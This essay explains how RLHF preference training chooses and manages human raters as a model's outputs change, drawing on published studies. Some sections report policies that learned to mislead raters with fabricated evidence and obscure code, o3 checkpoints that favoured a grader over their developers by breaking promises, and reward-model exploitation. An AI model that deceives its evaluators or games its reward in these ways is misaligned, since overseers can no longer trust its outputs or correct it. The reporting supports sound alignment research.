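# Whose judgments to seek as a model's outputs change during preference training

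## How preference training works and where raters enter

Preference training adjusts a language model by asking people which of its answers they like better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of example answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that developers add this step because safety, politeness and tone are hard to capture in a single correct answer, and because people can often compare two answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one. The survey is named after the best-known form of preference training, usually shortened to RLHF.

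People judge the model's answers, and training on their judgments changes the answers the model gives. People who were suited to judging the early answers may not be suited to judging the later ones, so whoever runs the training has to decide whom to ask next.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*. It can produce many different answers to a prompt (a question or instruction), some more probable than others, and training shifts those probabilities. Researchers call the people who judge the answers annotators, labellers, teachers or evaluators, among other names; *rater* here covers them all. The simplest form of the training loop has four steps.

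1. The policy produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one. This judgment is a *preference comparison*. If several raters judge the same pair, the developers also have to combine their verdicts, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as a step of its own.
3. The developers fit a *reward model* to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, a score for the answer. Fitting adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to outscore the ones they rejected.
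4. The policy generates a great many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started.

Raters enter only at step 2. In step 4, the policy learns about human taste only through a scoring program that extrapolates from the pairs those raters judged.

One variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it needs raters just as much. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check answers automatically instead of using raters. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks do not capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

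### The choice formula

Raters make mistakes, and they make more of them when two answers are nearly as good as each other. The standard model of this goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, use a version with a term for the rater, which comes to this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here Δ is the *quality gap*, the true quality of answer A minus that of answer B, and β is the rater's *reliability*, or how strongly the rater's choices follow the gap. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call β rationality. Many RLHF papers also use β for the strength of the penalty in step 4, which has nothing to do with raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the formula to the Elo system in chess,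 where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

If answer A is better than answer B by 2 units, a rater with β = 1 picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. At a gap of 0.5 the probability falls to 62%, and at zero it is 50%. When the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.5, an equally careful rater goes from 12 wrong labels in a hundred to 38, only because the two answers have become more alike. Getting back to 88% at the smaller gap would take a rater with β = 4.

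β and Δ enter the formula only as a product, so when labels look increasingly random, a developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether the answers have converged or the raters have become less reliable. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in deciding whom to ask.

Experience also suggests that raters are less reliable than the formula implies. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person responds at random one time in ten, even when the choice is obvious. On that assumption, the 88% falls to 84% and can't exceed 95%, however wide the gap. Using a single β per person is also a simplification, since someone may judge one subject well and another badly.

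### Fixed comparisons and fresh ones

Developers can collect all their comparisons before the policy starts to change, or keep collecting as it changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches. In *offline* training, raters judge only the starting model's answers, and developers then fit the reward model once and train the policy against it. In *periodic* training, developers collect a block of comparisons (25,600 in this experiment), train a policy, collect the next block on that policy's answers, and retrain on all the comparisons so far. In fully *online* training, they update both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. *Online preference learning*, in the broad sense, includes both periodic and fully online training, since raters in both judge what the current policy produces.

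Asghari's team at Google DeepMind found a large advantage for fresh comparisons. Their best method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. But besides collecting labels online, that method also selected the pairs of answers on which the reward model was least certain. The labels came from a simulated rater rather than people. This rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger system than the policy, and it turned its scores into choices using the formula above. Because a simulated rater does not tire or change its standards, the result is evidence about when to collect labels and on which pairs, but it provides little evidence about how people would have coped.

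*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing implementations as offline. But *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the systems that have used repeated rounds, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers add new labels to the reward model's training data at each iteration.

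### Why old labels mislead

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labeling only the starting model's answers can fail, even with unlimited labels.

The argument starts from the fact that a reward model is generally not flexible enough to reproduce human preferences exactly. Fitting therefore puts the errors on answers that seldom appear in the training data, where they add least to the training loss. If the training data come from the starting policy, the reward model will be most accurate on the kind of answer that policy gives. Training then moves the policy toward other kinds of answer, for which a different reward model would have been the best fit. More labels on the old answers only give a more precise estimate of the reward model that best fits those answers. Similarly, a straight line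 fitted to one stretch of a curve may fit that stretch well, but adding more points from the same stretch will not make it fit the next.

*Distribution shift* is the usual RLHF term for the difference between the answers a reward model was trained on and the ones the policy now gives. Statisticians call it covariate shift. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, some of which score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target can stop being a good measure. It cites experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which optimizing against an imperfect reward model eventually made answers worse, as scored by a stronger one.

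The obvious fix is to have people compare the new answers. Ackermann and colleagues call that costly and time-consuming, and propose reusing the old labels. They weight each old comparison by the probability of its two answers under the current policy, divided by their probability under the starting policy. Comparisons that resemble what the policy now produces then count for more when the developers refit the reward model. In a summarization test with a small model, where a larger reward model stood in for the human raters, the policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, against 62.9% with ordinary training. In another run, with the language model GPT-4.1 nano as the rater, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%.

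It is less clear how much of this gain came from the weights. The method also lets the policy move further from its starting point. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised ordinary training from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. To keep the weights stable, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which reduces a ratio of a million between two weights to about 1.01. The theory doesn't depend on these experiments, but they are only a weak test of it.

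The probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so it cancels. The correction therefore assumes that raters would judge a given pair the same way late in training as they did early on. A frozen reward model used in place of raters always meets this assumption, but people may not, because their standards can shift as the answers change. Reweighting also cannot correct a label that was wrong when the rater gave it.

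Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, also try to avoid the expense of fresh human labels. They use the reward model to grade the policy's new answers and train it on the clearest of those grades, without any human judgment of the new answers. This raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks modestly, from 76.0 to 77.3.

### The first experiments

Before this loop became known for training chatbots, Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. The researchers also tried providing all the labels at the beginning, using synthetic labels computed from the game score, and the programs often did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, one sometimes learned to avoid losing points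 but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the loop to language. The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, tiny by present standards. Raters supplied by the labelling company Scale AI chose the best of four answers rather than the better of two, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more answers. Two tasks involved continuing a passage of fiction, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two involved summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

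In the online version, the team fitted the reward model before training and then refitted it 19 times, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. Labels came in faster at the start, with three quarters of those planned for the run itself due by the halfway point. There were 60,000 labels for two million practice answers, so the policy produced nearly all of its answers without a person judging them.

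Fresh labels made no visible difference to style, but they did matter for summaries. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline models tied at 50–50 on cheerfulness, and the online model led 52–48 on description. The researchers suggest the style tasks may have needed very little data. Raters preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's by 64 to 36 on Reddit posts and 65 to 35 on news. The Reddit figure is 71% in the paper's introduction, and the difference is not explained.

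Results from real raters like these are rare and valuable, but they are noisy. Training runs varied a good deal, and repeating them with people was expensive. The model trained on 60,000 Reddit labels lost 40–60 to one trained on 30,000. The final judges came from the same labelling service that supplied the training labels. The researchers call this practice "perilous" because it shows that the model has learned to produce what those raters prefer, without showing that the raters were right.

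The summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. On the Reddit task, two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a hired rater agreed only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Continuous collection made poor rating harder to catch, since a rater's labels could reach the reward model before anyone noticed a problem. Scale also screened raters with test questions built from the starting model's answers, and as the policy changed, those questions no longer resembled the outputs raters were judging.

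Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labels should be collected in large batches, with time to check each batch. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this the following year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They also trained their raters closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Each choice was between two summaries, so chance agreement would be 50%. Because the team changed both when it collected labels and how it worked with raters, the improvement cannot be credited to either change alone. The team called its method "offline", but raters were judging summaries from updated policies, so by the definitions above it was online learning in rounds.

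Fresh labels can also do harm if their source is poor. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, an existing reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels, and online training did worse than offline. The paper's explanation is that the policy kept adapting to the labeller's biases, which grew stronger with each step.

### New labels, but from whom?

As a model's answers change during training, the new answers need labels, and there are five main views about who should provide them. The first is to keep the same *generalists*, raters without professional knowledge of the subject, throughout training. The second is to use *specialists*, matching each answer to someone with professional knowledge of its field. The third, which draws on *active learning*, is to send each comparison to the rater whose label is expected to improve the reward model most. The fourth is to use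 an *AI judge*, a language model that compares answers in a person's place, for most of the labeling and keep people for cases where its judgment is uncertain. The fifth is to choose raters who have a claim to decide how the model behaves.

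## How human judgments change as the answers change

Which of these views fits a training run depends partly on how the answers have changed. They can become so close in quality that a careful rater can barely tell which is better. They can drift away from the answers the reward model was trained on, so that its scores become inaccurate even though people still judge the answers accurately. Or they can become more convincing without becoming more correct. Researchers have seen all three with real raters, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

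### Answers become harder to tell apart

Meta trained its Llama 2 chatbots on human comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, growing from 5,561 in the first batch to 249,356 in the last. Raters wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, and chose one. They rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Over the 14 batches, the share of comparisons rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell.

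The researchers' explanation is that a better chatbot more often produces two equally good answers, so Δ in the choice formula was shrinking. That is probably right, but other things changed over the same weeks. Meta brought in more raters and asked for harder prompts and longer conversations, while the existing raters grew more familiar with the work. The average example, meaning the conversation plus one answer, grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,008. A rater with nearly twice as much to read may be unsure because of the length, even when one answer is better.

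In the same paper's final evaluation, three raters judged each pair of answers, one from Llama 2 and one from a rival chatbot. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was lower when the two chatbots were about equally good, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and higher when one was clearly better. These judgments all came from one evaluation rather than successive months of work, so agreement can evidently fall without raters getting tired or careless.

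Close pairs are also hard for the reward model. Touvron and colleagues tested their helpfulness reward model on held-out comparisons. It predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called the chosen answer "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the bottom category. Guessing would get 50%. Average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of pairs. Suppose the four categories make up 40, 30, 20 and 10% of an early batch, and 10, 20, 30 and 40% of a later one. With the same accuracy in each category, the reward model would score about 70% on the early batch and 62% on the later one.

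The most direct remedy is to ask several people about each pair, but this quickly gets expensive. Suppose each rater is right 62% of the time, as in the earlier example with a gap of 0.5. If they make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three is right 68% of the time. It takes more than twenty raters to match the 88% accuracy of one rater at the wider gap.

Meta tried using the strength ratings in training, by requiring the reward model to put more distance between two scores when the rater had seen a bigger difference. With the larger of two settings for that distance, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the "significantly better" pairs and slipped from 54.5% to 54.3% on the near-ties. The researchers accepted that trade because they thought accuracy on clearly different answers mattered most for improving the chatbot. Their argument is fair early in training, but it weakens as the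 policy improves, because fewer of its answers are clearly worse than the alternative and further progress has to come from finer distinctions.

The other approach was to change the questions. Raters began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to more complex ones that taught the chatbot new skills. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same policy for the next generation. Its developers made prompts more complex after each round and aimed them at areas where the model lagged. When they taught it to use tools such as a search engine and a code interpreter, raters started with single exchanges, then moved to whole dialogues, and finally to data analysis and tasks that needed several tool calls in a row. The raters compared individual messages rather than finished conversations, and rewrote one when both options had major problems.

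Harder prompts give the policy more ways to fail, which widens the quality gap between its answers again. This helps only if the rater can see the failures. Most people can spot a bad limerick, but a generalist may miss a subtle mistake in a data analysis and rate the two answers as tied, or even prefer the flawed one. Length also limits what people can judge. Llama 3's developers found it largely impractical to have people annotate examples with very long documents, because the reading was so tedious and slow, and they relied mostly on synthetic data for those.

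### Reward models fall behind the policy

A reward model can also lose accuracy through distribution shift. *CharacterFlywheel* measures this unusually directly, in Meta's work on AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers trained a series of reward models, each on all the human comparisons available up to a different date in late 2024, and tested each model on every batch of comparisons, including batches collected after its training ended.

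Raters made two kinds of comparison. For static comparisons, they read a finished conversation and judged the last reply. For interactive comparisons, they chatted with the character and judged its replies turn by turn. The table gives the percentage of rater choices that each reward model predicted correctly, with static comparisons first and interactive ones second.

| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
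|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The reward models scored between about 55% and 62% on static conversations from batches collected after their training, and between 50% and 55%, close to guessing, on interactive ones. Their accuracy had already dropped in the next batch, less than a month later.

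The December column helps identify the cause. The September reward model predicted 57.5% of the static choices in that batch, and the December model predicted 74.2%. No reward model could have reached 74% if the answers had been too close to separate or the raters had been choosing more or less at random. The new labels therefore contained a learnable pattern that the September model did not capture.

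The table doesn't show whether the pattern was new because the answers had changed or because the raters had. The developers kept their instructions to raters nearly constant, and adding later batches did not reduce the reward model's accuracy on earlier ones, which is evidence against an outright conflict between old and new standards. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a large reward model could learn to apply one standard to conversations like September's and another to conversations like December's.

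*CharacterFlywheel* also reports an experiment on noisy labels, in which three raters independently judged each pair in a sample of user conversations. The developers trained a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair. Training raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when tested against a single random label, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on the pairs where all three raters agreed. The unanimous pairs are easier, but a developer who tests a reward model against single labels may still miss a real improvement, and money for repeated judgments may be better spent on the test set than on the training set. The developers limit this advice to judgments of how engaging a reply is, and think that factual work may need stricter agreement.

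In the chatbot's twelfth version, training exploited the reward model's errors. Before releasing it, the developers compared it with its predecessor using two reward models, one trained on conversations with the public and the other on internal test conversations. The new version won 70.7% of comparisons under the first reward model but only 43.7% under the second. In a live trial, depth of user engagement fell by 2.9%, while the number of people engaging barely changed. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. Engagement is a commercial target and doesn't measure whether the replies were good, but the trial does show that a reward model meant to represent users usually gave higher scores to a version they engaged with less deeply.

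The usual remedy is to collect fresh comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this at Anthropic, with a language model of 52 billion parameters that chatted with crowdworkers. At each turn the crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. The helpfulness data came in three parts:

- 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model;
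- 52,000 comparisons of replies that an early reward model had picked out as the best of several, usually 16;
- 22,000 comparisons of replies from models already trained on preferences, which the team replaced about once a week for five weeks.

A reward model trained on all three parts predicted 74% of choices on held-out comparisons from the first, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Because it had trained on all three, being out of date does not explain the decline. Bai and colleagues suggest that telling sophisticated answers apart takes more skill, that there were fewer very good answers to learn from, and that two good answers tend to be close in quality. The decline appeared even though they had already discarded the comparisons in which crowdworkers reported the weakest preference. The growing number of near-ties in Llama 2's data seems to reflect the same problem. In Meta's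 chatbot data, by contrast, the 17-point gap on the December batch closed once the reward model had trained on new labels.

Fresh comparisons still helped. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on only the 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from all three parts, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. This is better evidence than most because neither the amount of data nor the training recipe can explain the result. Changes in the crowdworkers who supplied the comparisons could partly explain it, because the team did not keep the same people throughout and thought the quality of their work had probably improved. The later labels may therefore have been better as well as fresher.

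A developer who has collected new labels has to decide what to do with the old ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of training. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters and supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions. The policy had only 410 million parameters. The researchers trained its own, smaller reward model on the newest labels alone, on a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, or on everything collected so far.

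Training on the pooled labels from every round worked best, at least partly because there were more of them. By the fourth round, there were as many as four times more pooled labels than new ones. The fixed-size sample lacked that advantage and did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. *Overoptimisation*, which is Goodhart's law applied to a reward model, became milder each round but never disappeared. Most methods gained little after the third round. Restarting the policy from the same early version each time also helped, because badly overoptimised policies were hard to correct.

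*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the same choice in a real system, where each round's reward model was trained on all the preference data available. But Wolf and colleagues simulated a rater whose standard never changed. If people's standards shifted between rounds, pooling the data would average the old and new standards.

The same raters can supply the new labels for this remedy, as long as they can still judge the new answers well.

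### Approval parts from correctness

The more serious possibility is that raters no longer judge the answers well and nobody notices. Anthropic's data contained small signs of this. The team told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward honest replies, but the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem on two tasks where the right answer was known. In the first, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average). The policies were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

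For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork. They had experience with this kind of reading, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. The programming raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They had ten minutes, and could write their own tests and run the program. The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after preference training, and they earned more when their verdicts were right. The team drew 250 questions at random for each task.

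The team trained two versions of the reading policy, one with a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, and the other with a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The team rewarded the programming policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed.

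| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the raters faced the same questions and equally wrong answers. In the middle row, they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

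Wen and colleagues also looked at how the policies did it. The trained reading policy invented evidence, as the untrained one had, but its inventions were more relevant and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow it fell back on writing tests, usually a few simple ones, and wrong programs from the trained policy could pass them all, while those from the untrained policy typically failed the first.

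Carelessness does not seem to explain the programming result. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten raters had a higher error rate on those programs, though with so few people the statistical evidence is thin (p = 0.049). The evidence is stronger for the reading task, where error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two versions. When the team rewarded the policies for correctness, their outputs became more accurate and people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, since the same training method could produce better answers.

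The reading task was very hard for the raters. Five thousand tokens is roughly 3,500 to 4,000 words, too much to read carefully in three minutes, so raters had to skim the passage and rely on the policy's argument. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so the time they spent is little evidence of how hard they tried. In programming, the researchers chose the two-test reward because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, so the reward copied the raters' shortcut by design. The results are good evidence about hurried raters and rewards that copy them. The study did not vary the raters' skill, and it does not show how much a specialist or an extra half hour would have helped.

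Wen's policies could mislead their judges without representing them at all, because training favoured outputs that scored well. But a more capable model can learn what its grader rewards and act on that knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one long training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

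A model trying to please its grader behaves exactly like a model doing what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of each saved version of the model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

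A version from early in the run broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations on harmless matters of style, such as the choice of quotation marks, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average, though the amount varied by test. When the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, the models' behavior changed comparatively little over the run.

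Højmark and colleagues found that a model can become more responsive to its grader's preferences as training goes on, at the expense of what its developers want. Their grader was automated, and their models had gone through a different kind of training from the preference loop. They did not test whether a policy learns to side with human raters in the same way. If it does, it could learn to exploit weaknesses in the rater pool. Replacing the raters would change whose approval the policy learns to win, but would help only to the extent that the new raters' approval followed the truth more closely.

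More labels from the same raters don't help here, because they would make the reward model match more closely the judgments that the policy has learned to exploit. Harder prompts can reopen a narrow quality gap between answers, but in this case they can make matters worse by moving the answers further beyond what the raters can check. This case calls for better checking, through more time, access to sources, thorough tests, or raters who know the subject.

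### Why falling agreement does not identify the cause

How often raters agree with one another is a poor guide to which of these changes has happened. Developers often track it because it is easy to measure and doesn't require knowing the right answers.

If two raters independently pick answer A with probability p each, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At a gap of 2 and β = 1, p is 0.88 and they agree 79% of the time. If either the gap shrinks to 0.5 or the raters tire and their β falls to 0.25, p drops to 0.62 and they agree 53% of the time. If the only problem is an outdated reward model, their agreement need not change, because they still judge as well as they did when they produced its training data.

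Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the formula's result, so two raters who are each wrong 88% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 88% of the time. As a wrong answer becomes more persuasive, agreement about it falls toward 50% and then rises again.

Wen and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how often two raters would agree on a wrong output, if every rater had the same chance of approving any wrong output. With the Chatbot Arena reward, that chance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, so agreement would have risen from 50% to 58%. In programming, the chance rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, so agreement would have fallen from 58% to 50%. The actual figures would differ because some wrong outputs are more persuasive than others. But a developer who tracked only agreement could have concluded that the raters were getting better at one task and worse at the other, when they were being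 fooled more often on both.

A better way to check whether the reward model is out of date is to train a new one on part of the latest batch and test it on the rest. If accuracy rises a lot, as it did from 57.5% to 74.2% in Meta's chatbot data, the old model was out of date. If accuracy stays low, as it did on Anthropic's last set of comparisons, the answers are probably close in quality or the labels noisy.

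Strength ratings can help with that last distinction, since raters who see a real difference should report it. But they fail in the most important case, when raters are confident and wrong. After training, raters on Wen's reading task more often approved wrong answers with complete confidence, which in a strength rating would look like a large, real gap in quality. Only a comparison with something other than the ordinary labels can expose this, such as questions with known answers, hidden tests, or a sample that experts check without a time limit.

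A check against known answers shows that raters are making more mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the answers have become harder to judge or the raters have changed. To find out which, a developer also needs *anchor items*, a fixed set of comparisons that raters judge again in later rounds.

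## The case for keeping a stable pool of general raters

The simplest plan is to keep asking the people who judged the first answers. If the raters stay the same, a change in their labels is more likely to come from the model. Most people who use a chatbot are not specialists, so generalists should react to it much as its users do. Developers can also afford to hire many generalists, whose mistakes partly cancel out if they are independent.

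### What stability buys

Developers want to know whether this month's model is better than last month's, and new raters make that comparison less reliable. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic faced this problem when they scored models by how often crowdworkers preferred one to another. The scores were closer together than in an earlier Anthropic experiment. The team pointed mainly to a change in how the models picked their words, but thought a different mix of crowdworkers might have contributed. The crowdworkers may also have come to expect more after talking mostly to better models. Keeping the same people would have ruled out only the change of mix. Developers need anchor items to detect a change in expectations.

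Switching the company that supplies the raters may also change the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected through two companies. Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and coding questions, and a company called Translated managed those for languages other than English. Judgments from Scale's raters clustered around "better", and those from Translated's around a tie. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained their raters differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A developer who switched companies mid-run could mistake such a difference for a sign that the policy's answers had converged.

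A stable team of raters can still apply a changing standard, because developers change the instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI amended its raters' instructions over the course of training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written requests. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta's developers changed the questions they asked raters too, according to *CharacterFlywheel*, but they always kept two: whether a reply refused a request it should have accepted, and whether it repeated a stock pattern.

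### How well generalists stand in for users

An ordinary reader's reaction is the main thing to measure for many of the tasks people give a chatbot. No profession qualifies someone to say which of two birthday poems is nicer, for example. Raters labeled about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering.

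Meta's chat characters are the best evidence for this part of the case. The developers used comparisons by trained raters as the main source of reward because they found signals from users, such as emoji reactions, too noisy for that role. Seven of the eight versions released to the public nevertheless beat the baseline on user engagement in week-long live trials. The largest gains were 8.8% in how many people engaged and 19.4% in how deeply they engaged. Each version also involved other changes in data and training, so the gains can't all be attributed to the raters' labels, but people hired to judge which reply was more engaging seem to have predicted the public's behavior fairly well.

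Raters are still not a sample of users. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. They were also judging answers to other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that a rater who reads only the prompt may misunderstand what its writer wanted. It is a separate question whether resembling users would give raters a claim to decide how the model behaves.

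The argument from cost is stronger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, and the labelling company set hourly rates between $28 and $90, depending on education and country. OpenAI got more comparisons from its raters' time by having them rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons from one reading of the prompt. But those comparisons overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

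### Two ways to choose the pool

OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on generalists in 2022, but they chose them very differently.

| | Ouyang and colleagues (OpenAI) | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Team | About 40 contractors, from Upwork and Scale AI | Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork; about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data |
| Basis for selection | Agreement with researchers, quality of sample answers, ability to spot sensitive content | Sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model |
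| Guidance | Detailed written instructions and a shared chat room | Mostly the workers' own idea of what is helpful |
| Reported agreement | 72.6% between raters | About 63% between raters and researchers |

OpenAI screened candidates by having them flag sensitive passages and rank model answers, then comparing the results with its researchers' own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but these were soft cutoffs, and they used their judgment to make the final choice.

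Anthropic's team guessed that people who wrote well and steered the model into interesting discussions would also be better judges of its replies. Spot-checking their writing was easier than checking their labels. The team hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

The two agreement rates in the table measure different things, so they do not show that OpenAI's raters were better. A comparison within OpenAI's project is more useful. The team hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, to see whether people who had supplied no training data would also prefer InstructGPT. They did, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters. Raters evidently did not need screening to agree with one another. But screening was meant to find raters whose judgments were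 closer to the researchers' or who were more alert to harmful content, and it may have done that.

Ouyang and colleagues also divided their training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the excluded group 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that a developer can replace general raters who leave with others from the same source, which makes a large pool easier to maintain but weakens the argument for keeping the same individuals.

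Selecting raters for agreement also has a drawback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgments to new cases from raters who supply independent evidence. OpenAI's screening suits the first role. But once a developer has kept the people who agree with its researchers, their agreement is poor evidence that the public would agree too. Anthropic's method avoids this problem, but 20 people supply most of the data, so the judgments are not very diverse. If several of those people share a bias toward long answers, the reward model will learn it.

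There is some evidence that tolerating disagreement among raters does little harm. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers themselves did, as one would expect if individual errors cancelled out over the many thousands of labels used to fit the model. The test used only about 320 comparisons, which the team suspected were unrepresentative. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their raters closely, found that excluding raters with poorer agreement did not make the reward model more accurate, and that labels given with low confidence were also worth keeping.

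### When more votes help and when they hurt

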